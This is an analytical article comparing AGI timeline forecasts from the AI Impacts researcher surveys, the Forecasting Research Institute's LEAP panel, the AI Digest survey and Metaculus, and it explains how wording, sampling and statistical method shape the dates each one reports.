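(The numbers of people for 2016 include some invalid answers. The paper's text gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016, and its appendix gives 2138.)

These dates don't follow a steady trend. The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then shifted earlier by 13 years in fourteen months. Two more shifts of that size would put it in 2021, which is in the past. The FAOL date shifted later by 28 years and then earlier by 48.

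"Timelines shortened by 13 years" fairly describes the change in the averaged curve. It does not mean that researchers changed their minds by 13 years or that AI made 13 years' worth of progress in one, because the survey measured neither.

### Different people in each wave

AI Impacts draws a new sample for every wave. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 answered. In 2023 it invited everyone it could reach from six venues, and 2,778 answered. Some people probably took part both times, but Grace and colleagues compared the groups as a whole and didn't measure whether individuals changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute can measure this with its panel because it asks the same people some questions again.

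Suppose a newspaper asks train passengers every year how long a new tram line will take to open, and the average answer falls from twelve years to eight. The passengers may have become more hopeful, or more hopeful people may have started taking the train. A similar change in who was asked is the obvious worry about the 2023 survey, since four of its six venues were new to the survey.

The new venues don't explain the change, because their authors gave almost the same HLMI date as the NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 sample. The two groups also differed by less than half a year on all but four of the individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compared. Their FAOL dates differed by 6.3 years, which is still small compared with the 48-year change.

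The mix of nationalities may have changed too, but even if the share of respondents who had studied in Asia had risen from zero to 100%, that would explain only 11 of the 13 years.

Grace and colleagues also checked whether the change could be due to chance in who answered. They used Yuen's test, which compares two averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. This suits the survey because a few answers of "never" would dominate an ordinary average. If opinion hadn't changed, a difference as large as the one they found would turn up about once in 10,000 surveys for HLMI (p = .0001) and about five times in 1,000 for FAOL (p = .0052).

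The tests cover only the fixed-probabilities group, the people who named years. In that group, the trimmed average for HLMI fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4), and the one for FAOL fell by 37.5 years (interval 13 to 62). The evidence for the people who gave probabilities is less direct. In 2023 they put HLMI 34 years away, which was later than the other group's forecast but still sooner than the 37 years the two groups together gave in 2022.

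So researchers' opinion very probably shifted between the two waves, by something like a decade, though the exact figure of 13 years is uncertain. The tests can't show why. Between the waves, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, well-known researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Respondents may have been impressed by the new systems, or they may have spent more time thinking about the question.

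### Thirteen years, or ten percentage points

How far a 50% date moves depends on how steep the curve is as well as how much people's opinions changed. Where the curve is flat, a small change in probability moves the date a long way.

The 2022 curve put the chance of HLMI by 2060 at 50%. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and, by Adamczewski's figures, 80% in 2110, so it must be at roughly 60% by 2060. The same change can be described as a 50% date thirteen years earlier or as a rise from 50% to about 60% in the chance of HLMI by 2060, but the second description sounds much less dramatic.

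The FAOL date moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, nearly four times as far as the HLMI date. But the FAOL curve is so flat that those 48 years amount to only a few percentage points, so the underlying change in probability was probably smaller than for HLMI.

The earlier move, from 2136 to 2164, is hard to interpret because of the same flatness, and may be noise. It depends on answers from 97 people in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and the researchers didn't report a test for it.

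### Why a forecaster who learns nothing moves the date

Respondents think in years from now, but the researchers then report calendar dates, which can give the opposite impression. The 10% date for HLMI was nine years away in the 2016 survey and only four years away in the 2023 survey. But the calendar date moved from 2025 to 2027, which makes respondents look slightly more cautious about an early arrival.

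A calendar date stays the same only if the remaining wait gets one year shorter every year. Many reasonable forecasts don't behave like that. Suppose Omar, an invented forecaster, thinks that in any year when AGI hasn't yet arrived, it has one chance in fifteen of arriving. (Statisticians call this a constant hazard.) The probability that it arrives within n years is:

F(n) = 1 − (14/15)ⁿ

In 2016, Omar thinks that each year without AGI is followed by a one in fifteen chance of it arriving the next year. The total chance reaches 50% after about 10 years, so his median date is 2026. Six years pass without AGI, and he learns nothing that changes his estimate. His median is still about 10 years away, which now means 2032. A reporter could write that Omar's timeline had "slipped by six years", although his view of AI hasn't changed.

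Now suppose Omar had still said 2026 in 2022. He would have been giving AGI a 50% chance within four years, which requires a yearly chance of about 16%. His date would be unchanged, but he would have more than doubled his estimate of how likely AGI is in any given year.

For each HLMI date, the third column below gives the constant yearly chance that would produce the same median wait. The last column gives the date that a constant-hazard forecaster would have named if they had agreed with the 2016 date and learned nothing afterwards.

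| Wave | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Equivalent yearly chance | Published date | Date if nothing learned since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 1.5% | 2061 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 37 | 1.9% | 2060 | 2067 |
| 2023 | 24 | 2.8% | 2047 | 2068 |

The field became more optimistic about the pace of progress between 2016 and 2022, even though the published date moved by only one year and stayed near 2060. A constant-hazard forecaster, who assumes the same chance of AGI each year until it arrives, would have moved the date six years later, to 2067, if they had learned nothing from the research in between.

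The size of this drift depends on how the forecast spreads probability across the years. If a bridge is contracted to open in 2030, a forecaster gives it almost no chance of opening earlier, so her date hardly drifts as 2030 approaches. Few people have such definite beliefs about AI, and the averaged curve gives HLMI some chance in every year.

### Why single tasks moved by only one year

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The 2022 and 2023 waves shared 32 of these tasks. On average, their 50% dates moved 1.0 year earlier, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. This seems hard to reconcile with a 13-year change for HLMI.

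Most of the tasks were too close for their dates to move 13 years earlier. In 2023 respondents gave all but six of the full list of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years. A fairer comparison is the proportion by which the wait shrank. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, or about 35%. The same cut would reduce a wait of 6.3 years to 4.1. Since the second wave came fourteen months after the first, the calendar date would then be about one year earlier. The two results could therefore reflect much the same change of opinion about near and distant events.

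The longer waits fit this pattern. AI Impacts reported that researchers expected their own job to be fully automatable a quarter of a century earlier than they had in 2022. The expected wait for an AI that could write a *New York Times* bestseller also fell, by more than half, which put the date at about 2030. But the wait for one that could work out the physical laws of a virtual world seems to have grown.

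Forecasts for seven of the 32 tasks changed by a statistically significant amount at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. All seven moved earlier, and five involve speech or writing: translating speech, transcribing it, answering two kinds of difficult question, and writing the bestseller. We would expect this pattern if ChatGPT had changed people's minds, although the seven also include a two-legged robot winning a 5-kilometer race.

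The comparison with 2016 is more puzzling. The HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier, but the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks from that wave had moved later, and only three had moved earlier. The dates for three of the four occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, had also moved later. A skeptic could reasonably argue that AI had disappointed researchers on the things they could check, and they had become more optimistic only about the distant goal.

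The problem with that argument is that the team kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not AI could already do it. Respondents answer in years from now, and the fitted curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the 50% date always lies in the future. Suppose respondents in 2016 expected AI to manage some task by 2021, and it did. The 2023 survey would still produce a date of 2024 or later, and the task would count as having "moved later". Dates for tasks that AI hadn't yet managed would also drift later with time, as Omar's did. So we can't read the 15 later dates as 15 disappointments without checking each task against what AI could do by 2023.

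### Answers from October 2023

The newest date in the series, which PYMNTS presented as current in 2025, is now more than three years old. Someone who adopted the 2023 curve that October and then stopped following the news would still have to revise it, because it gave HLMI nearly a 10% chance of arriving by now and HLMI hasn't arrived. Ruling out those early years moves her median from 2047 to the early 2050s. Anyone who has followed the news has reasons to move the date earlier instead. On Metaculus, as Grace and colleagues note, the median date for AGI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

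One of the survey's tasks gives a more direct idea of how well the answers have held up. In 2023 the researchers asked when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, could solve one "without more input from humans". Their main example was the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them.

Grace and colleagues show the 50% date for this mathematical research task on a chart but don't print the year. The chart places it just after HLMI (2047), and the text puts it 20 years after writing a bestselling novel (about 2030), so it must be around 2050. The order is odd, because machines that could do every task better than people would presumably do mathematical research better too.

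AI has since helped solve two Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, a team at OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, with the company's model Claude. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof, which is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

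The more famous of the two proofs doesn't meet the survey's wording, because Alpöge contributed a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the two ideas to combine and "guided us to the right situation", after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that the collaboration lasted months and argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof alone. The months of collaboration are enough to fail the survey's condition, but the claim about current AI is harder to establish, since Alpöge's guidance doesn't show that the AI would have failed without him.

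The Navier–Stokes proof comes much closer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, which is nearly the survey's "list". A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. But when the agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. The staff also used a separate AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and pass them to the others. These later prompts drew on the agents' own results, so people supplied direction more than mathematics, though on a strict reading that is still human input.

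But the survey asked only what a leading lab could achieve within a year. Moving agents between problems and passing notes among them should be far easier to automate than finding the proof, so by the survey's definition the task has probably been feasible since September 2026, more than two decades before the 50% date.

One early success doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because a 50% chance by around 2050 still leaves some chance of success in 2026. The task is also unusually well publicized, and others on the list may be behind the forecast. But Metaculus users were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July they expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected it in about 2035.

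Respondents expected AI to solve a problem like this at about the time it could do everything else. The proofs are evidence against their forecasts as a whole, but don't show which part was wrong. HLMI may be closer than the 2047 date suggests, or mathematics may be a poor guide to other work, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while nobody can check a nurse's or a manager's decisions that way.

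### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote in the group's FAQ that the results were "coming soon", but its blog still listed none in May 2026. The subtitle of the group's newer survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, suggests that the dates have moved earlier again. That survey is the first place to look for a newer figure than 2047, but it matters when the respondents answered, because opinions collected in 2024 would already be about two years old.

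## 2050 and 2030: two recent panels that asked different people

The survey behind the 2047 date covers both manual and desk work. Two newer surveys leave out manual work, which should make their dates earlier, but only one produced an earlier date. In spring 2026, the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. Just over a year earlier, respondents to a survey on AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, gave a median of 2030 for a similar milestone.

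### What the LEAP panelists forecast

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Its 339 panelists are experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Just over half work in policy or economics, so "expert" covers a much wider group here than the published AI researchers who gave the 2047 date. In the first three waves, panelists spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their numbers.

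A group of superforecasters answers the same questions. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website.

Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included a question about AGI. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

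- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. (The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.)
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

To pass, a system would have to do 90% of a translator's tasks better than 90% of translators, and meet the same standard for tax lawyers, architects and every other desk profession. It would fail if it met that standard on only 80% of the tasks in even one profession.

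Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year in which they would expect this agreement, assuming it happens. The agreement could come some time after the system itself, since people would need to see it work in a great many occupations. LEAP is also a three-year project, so no vote is planned for the 2040s or later, when some panelists expected agreement.

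The median expert put the chance of majority agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The institute's post about these results gives two definitions of AGI. The main text uses the one above, but a footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but the footnote has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so it isn't obvious which definition would produce earlier dates. The institute ties its 80% figure to the main-text definition, so that one is safer to quote with the 2050 date.

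### Without the condition, about 2057

The experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They saw an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 and, if it does, an even chance that it comes by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). A headline saying that experts give AGI an even chance by 2050 would be wrong because it omits the condition that AGI comes before 2100.

The same multiplication works for any year. If G(t) is the probability by year t assuming that AGI comes before 2100, the overall probability is:

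F(t) = 0.8 × G(t)

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when G(t) is 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between those points puts the date in 2057 or 2058. The real curve probably reaches 62.5% slightly sooner, because it is flattening out, taking 11 years to rise from 25% to 50% and 15 years to rise from 50% to 75%. A smooth curve through all three points gives 2057.

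This calculation treats the panel as one person with one set of beliefs. But the 80% is the middle answer to one question and 2050 is the middle answer to another, and they may come from different people. Three invented panelists show what can go wrong:

| | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median year if it comes by then | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 95% | 2070 | About 2071 |
| Panelist B | 80% | 2035 | About 2040 |
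| Panelist C | 40% | 2050 | After 2100, if ever |

Their median probability is 80% and their median year is 2050, as in LEAP, but the median of their overall dates is about 2071, because the person with the median probability isn't the person with the median year. Real panelists' answers are probably more consistent. Someone who doubts that AGI will come this century is likely to give a late year even when told to assume it does, and if everyone's answers follow that pattern, the shortcut works well. So 2057 is a reasonable estimate, and the institute could improve on it by calculating each panelist's overall date and taking the median.

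The institute normally asks each panelist for a 25%, a 50% and a 75% forecast and reports the median answer to each. The range from 2039 to 2065 therefore reflects how unsure a typical expert is, but not how much the experts disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues measured both in the first three waves and found that variation within each person's forecast and variation between people contributed almost equally to the total, at 49% and 51%. If AGI dates behave the same way, a range that also included disagreement would be roughly 40% wider, covering about 37 years instead of 26.

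### The superforecasters' 2047

The superforecasters' median is the same year as the date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but this is a coincidence and doesn't mean the two groups confirm each other. The system the superforecasters were forecasting needs to do only desk work and may cost five times as much as a person, which makes it a much easier target than the researchers' HLMI. If the two groups had the same view of AI, the superforecasters should have given an earlier year.

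Their 2047 also assumes that AGI comes before 2100, which the researchers' date doesn't. The institute's post doesn't give the superforecasters' 25% and 75% years, but if their curve has the same shape as the experts' and runs three years ahead of it, their overall median is around 2054 or 2055. They had also seen two and a half more years of progress when they answered. The requirement that most panelists agree makes their date later, but it would have to add a very long delay to offset all of this. So the superforecasters were probably more cautious about AI in 2026 than the researchers had been in 2023.

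### A 23% chance, or 23% of a panel

In the first wave of LEAP, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues reported LEAP's first results in November 2025. The average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one. The 23% is the chance that the rapid scenario fits best of the three, not a forecast of AGI, although it looks like one.

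Within days, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, that the experts hadn't been giving probabilities. The question asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match. Bouchard compared this to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it slightly less likely should answer 0%, though both put its probability near 50%.

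AI progress is harder to judge than an eruption, so the panel's vote would be less lopsided, but a share of votes still doesn't reveal a probability. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 77% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share she expects on average is:

0.10 × 77% + 0.90 × 17% = 23%

Another expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and has more faith in the panel. He expects 80% of its members to choose "rapid" if it happens and only 4% if it doesn't. His average is also 23%, so the two experts gave the same answer even though he thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as she does. If the first expert had given the most likely result of the vote instead of the average, she would have said 17%.

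One of the report's authors defended the question in a reply to Bouchard, arguing that reasonable people may never agree on whether progress up to 2030 was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and so can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. The author at first also defended presenting the answers as probabilities, as long as the report made clear that they referred to the best match of the three scenarios. By December 2 the institute had changed the text. In the new version, the average expert expects that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the state of AI is closest to the rapid scenario. Copies of the first version, with "23% chance", are still online.

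Although the new wording matches the question, the experts may have meant something else by their answers. One LEAP forecaster admitted in the discussion to having misread the question as asking how likely each scenario was to get the most votes. If many others made the same mistake, the 23% is partly a probability after all, but readers can't tell from the published averages how many did.

Bouchard also objected that panelists couldn't choose less progress than the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Seeing that much progress labeled "slow" may have raised their idea of what is normal. The author answered that panelists who expected less could still pick the slow scenario as "best matching", and that some people thought it had already arrived.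 Finding out whether the labels affected panelists would require giving some of them different labels.

Gizmodo covered the same report under the headline *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and said superintelligence would arrive much later than companies had promised. The closest the report came to such a forecast was the scenario question, which went no further than 2030. The answers don't show when experts expect superintelligence, though they could support a story about experts doubting the boldest claims for the next five years.

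The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on what panelists will say, but it doesn't have the vote-share problem. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of panelists will agree, which either happens or doesn't.

### People who answered twice

LEAP's repeated questions can show whether individual panelists have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) took a similar approach in a 2019 survey of AI researchers, which included people who had already answered the 2016 wave of the survey behind the 2047 date. The paper's team believed that nobody had gone back to the same people for forecasts of AI progress before.

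In Wave 8 the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale devised by the American forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century) and agriculture at level 9 (the millennium). Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The average for members of the public who answered both times hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

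The comparison may not represent the whole panel. It leaves out about a third of the original 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, and people who lost interest in a monthly AI survey may have changed their minds less than those who stayed.

The averages also hide large changes in individual answers. About 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one, while the rest stayed within one level of their first answer. A survey of different people each time would have found only the small net rise. Some of the individual changes must be noise, since people may answer a hard question differently on different days. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same panel repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from this noise. Two rounds aren't enough for that, but a third would help, because people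 who really changed their minds in 2026 should stay near their new answers, while those who answered carelessly should drift back.

The repeated question was about AI's importance, so the answers don't show whether anyone had changed their AGI date. In Wave 8, the experts gave AI an average 35% chance of reaching level 9 or higher by 2040, although their overall chance of AGI by 2039 was only about 20%. Many of them evidently think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without doing every desk job. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the next wave, in which the panel turned to questions about harm.

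The panel seems to underestimate near-term progress. The institute acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, its report on Wave 4, that AI had outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). In Wave 8, panelists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, the evaluation organization METR published a result of 3.1 hours. This makes 2050 look only slightly late, because panelists can underestimate progress on tests and still be right that most desk work is much harder than tests.

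### 2030, from people who follow AI closely

In the AI Digest survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) mainly asked people to predict benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue and other measures for the end of 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and 421 people remained after the team filtered the data. A background question asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of "High Level Machine Intelligence", meaning AI that can do "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers". The median answer was 2030.

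These respondents opted in after the organizers promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew. The organizers note that several well-known AI researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have brought in some of those researchers' followers. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with the organizers, 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents put the chance of HLMI turning out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI considers this combination of short timelines and high worry fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

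The survey borrowed the term HLMI from the researchers' survey but added the word "cognitive", which excludes manual work. Epoch AI leaves out that word, giving the definition as "every task", and remarks that it seems to include robotics. Anyone who relied on that description would think that respondents expected machines to do plumbing and nursing by 2030, and would compare the date directly with 2047. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, co-written by the group that helped design the survey, includes "cognitive" but leaves out the condition about cost.

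Epoch AI also writes that half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% of them by 2040. Each respondent named only the year by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely, so the 90% is a share of respondents, not the group's estimate of the probability of HLMI by 2040. Someone who answered 2038 counts towards the 90% but sees only a 50% chance of HLMI by that year.

### Good scores on benchmarks

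The respondents predicted 2025 fairly well. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast for the best AI score at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning engineering, but they underestimated progress in cybersecurity and expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies reached.

The AI Futures Project writes that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, one might naively infer that AI is roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. The caution is warranted, because respondents who disagreed about when HLMI would arrive did about equally well on the benchmark questions. Epoch AI found that people who named 2030 or earlier scored −0.014 on average, while people who named a later year scored +0.059. That difference is tiny, given that scores on the survey's leaderboard ran from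 about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

One reason is that people can expect high benchmark scores and still predict a late date for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how well a high benchmark score predicts performance in real work. A year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement, even if both of them predict the results accurately.

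The comparison also included very few people who think like the median LEAP expert. Since 90% of respondents named 2040 or earlier, the "late" group consisted mostly of people who expected HLMI in the 2030s. People who said 2035 predicted what would happen in 2025 about as well as people who said 2028, but it is still unknown how well people who say 2050 would have done.

AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on January 25. Its forecasts cover benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion at the end of 2026, so nobody can score them until then.

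### Who answered, or what they were asked

The two surveys differ in nearly everything that can affect a date:

| | LEAP experts | AI Digest respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2050 | 2030 |
| When they answered | April to May 2026 | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| What AI must do | 90% of non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation | Every cognitive task |
| How well | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Better than human workers |
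| Cost | Up to five times that of human labor | Less than human workers |
| What has to happen | Most panelists agree that it exists | It exists |
| Assumption | AGI comes before 2100 | None |
| How people joined | The institute recruited them | They saw the survey and chose to take it |

Most of these differences should have made LEAP's date the earlier one. A system that does 90% of the tasks in each occupation at five times the cost of a person is easier to build than one that does all of them for less than a person costs. The assumption about 2100 also makes LEAP's date earlier. Without it, the experts' median is about 2057, around 27 years after the other group's.

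An older survey suggests how much the last few tasks can affect a forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to automate 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. That survey included manual work, and LEAP's 90% has to hold in every desk occupation separately, so the same doubling wouldn't apply here. But if AI Digest's respondents took "every cognitive task" literally, they expected something harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, and expected it much sooner.

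Some of the wording could have made LEAP's date later. The 90th-percentile professional is a higher standard than "human workers", if respondents read "human workers" as the average worker. The vote adds some delay. Mentioning 2100 may also have led panelists to think about the whole century, whereas AI Digest's respondents had come to predict the next twelve months. Answers to the tasks and occupations questions differed by 69 years, so nobody can rule out that wording added ten years or more here. Still, its effect would have to outweigh several differences that would have made LEAP's date earlier.

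Differences in who took part are therefore the likelier explanation for most of the gap. Letting people choose whether to take part can by itself change a median enormously. For example, a group of 10,000 people who follow AI might include 1,000 who expect HLMI by 2030. If 18% of those 1,000 take an online survey and only 2% of the other 9,000 do, the survey gets 180 people from each group. Half of its respondents then expect HLMI by 2030, compared with a tenth of the original 10,000.

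Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a milder version of this when they put the same questions to people at two large AI conferences and at a smaller one devoted to human-level AI. Every forecast differed by conference to a statistically significant degree, and people at the specialist conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to travel to a conference or subscribe to a newsletter about it.

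Experience is a less convincing explanation. Most of the respondents behind the 2030 date were junior, but the median researcher behind the 2047 date had also spent only five years in their area, and years in the field had no significant effect on the dates given in that survey.

LEAP's panel has its own selection problems. The institute chose people for their prominence, and only those willing to fill in a long survey every month could take part. Prominent people may have built their careers on an older picture of what AI can do, or they may have seen enough failed predictions to be rightly cautious. The institute found that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts in the first three waves, so a different mix of professions probably wouldn't have moved the 2050 date far. That comparison doesn't account for differences within a profession,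 such as whether a computer scientist reads AI safety newsletters.

The mathematics forecasts give some evidence that the two groups see AI differently, since different definitions of AGI can't explain a gap in forecasts for a test with fixed answers. LEAP's median expert, answering in 2025, expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030. The respondents on AI Digest had expected 40% by the end of 2025, and would probably have predicted well above 75% for a date five years later. By Todd's count, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026.

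The two groups could settle most of this by swapping questions. Each would split at random, with half of its members answering LEAP's question and half answering AI Digest's. The results might look like this, with invented years in the two cells that nobody has measured:

| | LEAP's question | AI Digest's question |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | 2050 | 2046 |
| AI Digest respondents | 2034 | 2030 |

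In this case, 16 of the 20 years would come from asking different people and four from the different wording. Swapping the two invented dates would reverse those numbers. The first result seems more likely, given how demanding AI Digest's definition is. The institute already has a panel that answers every month, and the LEAP author who replied to Bouchard said it was running tests of how wording affects the answers. The institute could fill in one of the missing cells by giving half of its experts the other definition of AGI.

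## 2027 and 2030: the two Metaculus questions

Most surveys ask people for a date once. Members of the forecasting website Metaculus can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so its dates are usually newer than any survey's. The site has two main questions about AGI, one for a "weakly general" system and a harder one for a "general" system. Metaculus showed these forecasts in the second half of 2026, possibly as early as July:

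| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 23, 2026 | September 3, 2027 | November 1, 2029 | About 1,800 |
| General AI | March 26, 2028 | November 8, 2030 | October 2036 | About 1,900 |

Neither question asks when AI will match people at work in general. Each asks when a single system will pass four particular tests.

### How the site makes a median

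Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains that anyone can sign up and forecast. Members don't stake money. On a date question, each member draws a probability curve by combining up to five bell-shaped curves. The result can extend past the last available date, which is around 2200 for the AGI questions. In early 2025, members gave a 1.7% probability to general AI arriving later than that.

A forecast stands until the member changes or withdraws it. The site combines all the standing forecasts into a median that gives recent ones more weight. If three members say 2028, 2032 and 2040, the ordinary median is 2032. But if the 2028 forecast is new and counts three times as much as each of the others, it carries more than half the total weight, and the weighted median is 2028. (The site's actual weights are less extreme.)

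The median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's example, three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who said 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

Members with a good record don't get extra weight. Until November 2024 the site maintained a second forecast that favored its more accurate members, but on questions resolved in 2021 it was barely better than the ordinary median. Its Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.107, against 0.108 for the median. Members can normally see the current median before they enter their own forecast, so the opinions of the site's 1,900 forecasters are not independent.

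Members earn points for accuracy. On a date question, the score depends on the logarithm of the probability density a member gave to the correct date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows that under a logarithmic rule people do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a die has a one in six chance of landing on six will score worse in the long run by saying 5% or 30%.

The reward for an accurate AGI forecast is tiny, though. The site averages each score over the whole period a question is due to stay open, and counts zero for any time left after an early answer. The general question opened in August 2020 and closes in December 2199. If the answer turns out to be November 2030, the question will have been live for about 10.2 of its 179.3 years. The highest possible score on the site's Baseline scale, which compares a forecast with a flat curve, is 183 for a date question.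 A member who had made the best possible forecast on the first day and kept it would therefore get:

183 × 10.2 / 179.3 ≈ 10 points

The average on questions of this type is 13. So the scoring gives members no reason to misstate their views on AGI, but very little reason to keep them up to date. The site has a good record overall, with events given a 70% chance happening about 70% of the time, but that record comes from settled questions.

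### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

The weak question opened in January 2020. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its text, which describes the tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". The system must be able to:

- Consistently pass a Turing test at the standard set for the Loebner Prize's silver award. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest of this kind.
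- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande. These tests use sentences like "The ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long" and ask what "it" refers to.
- Score at the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
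- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

One "unified" system has to do all four, so four specialized programs bundled together wouldn't count. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, or name the objects it sees in the game.

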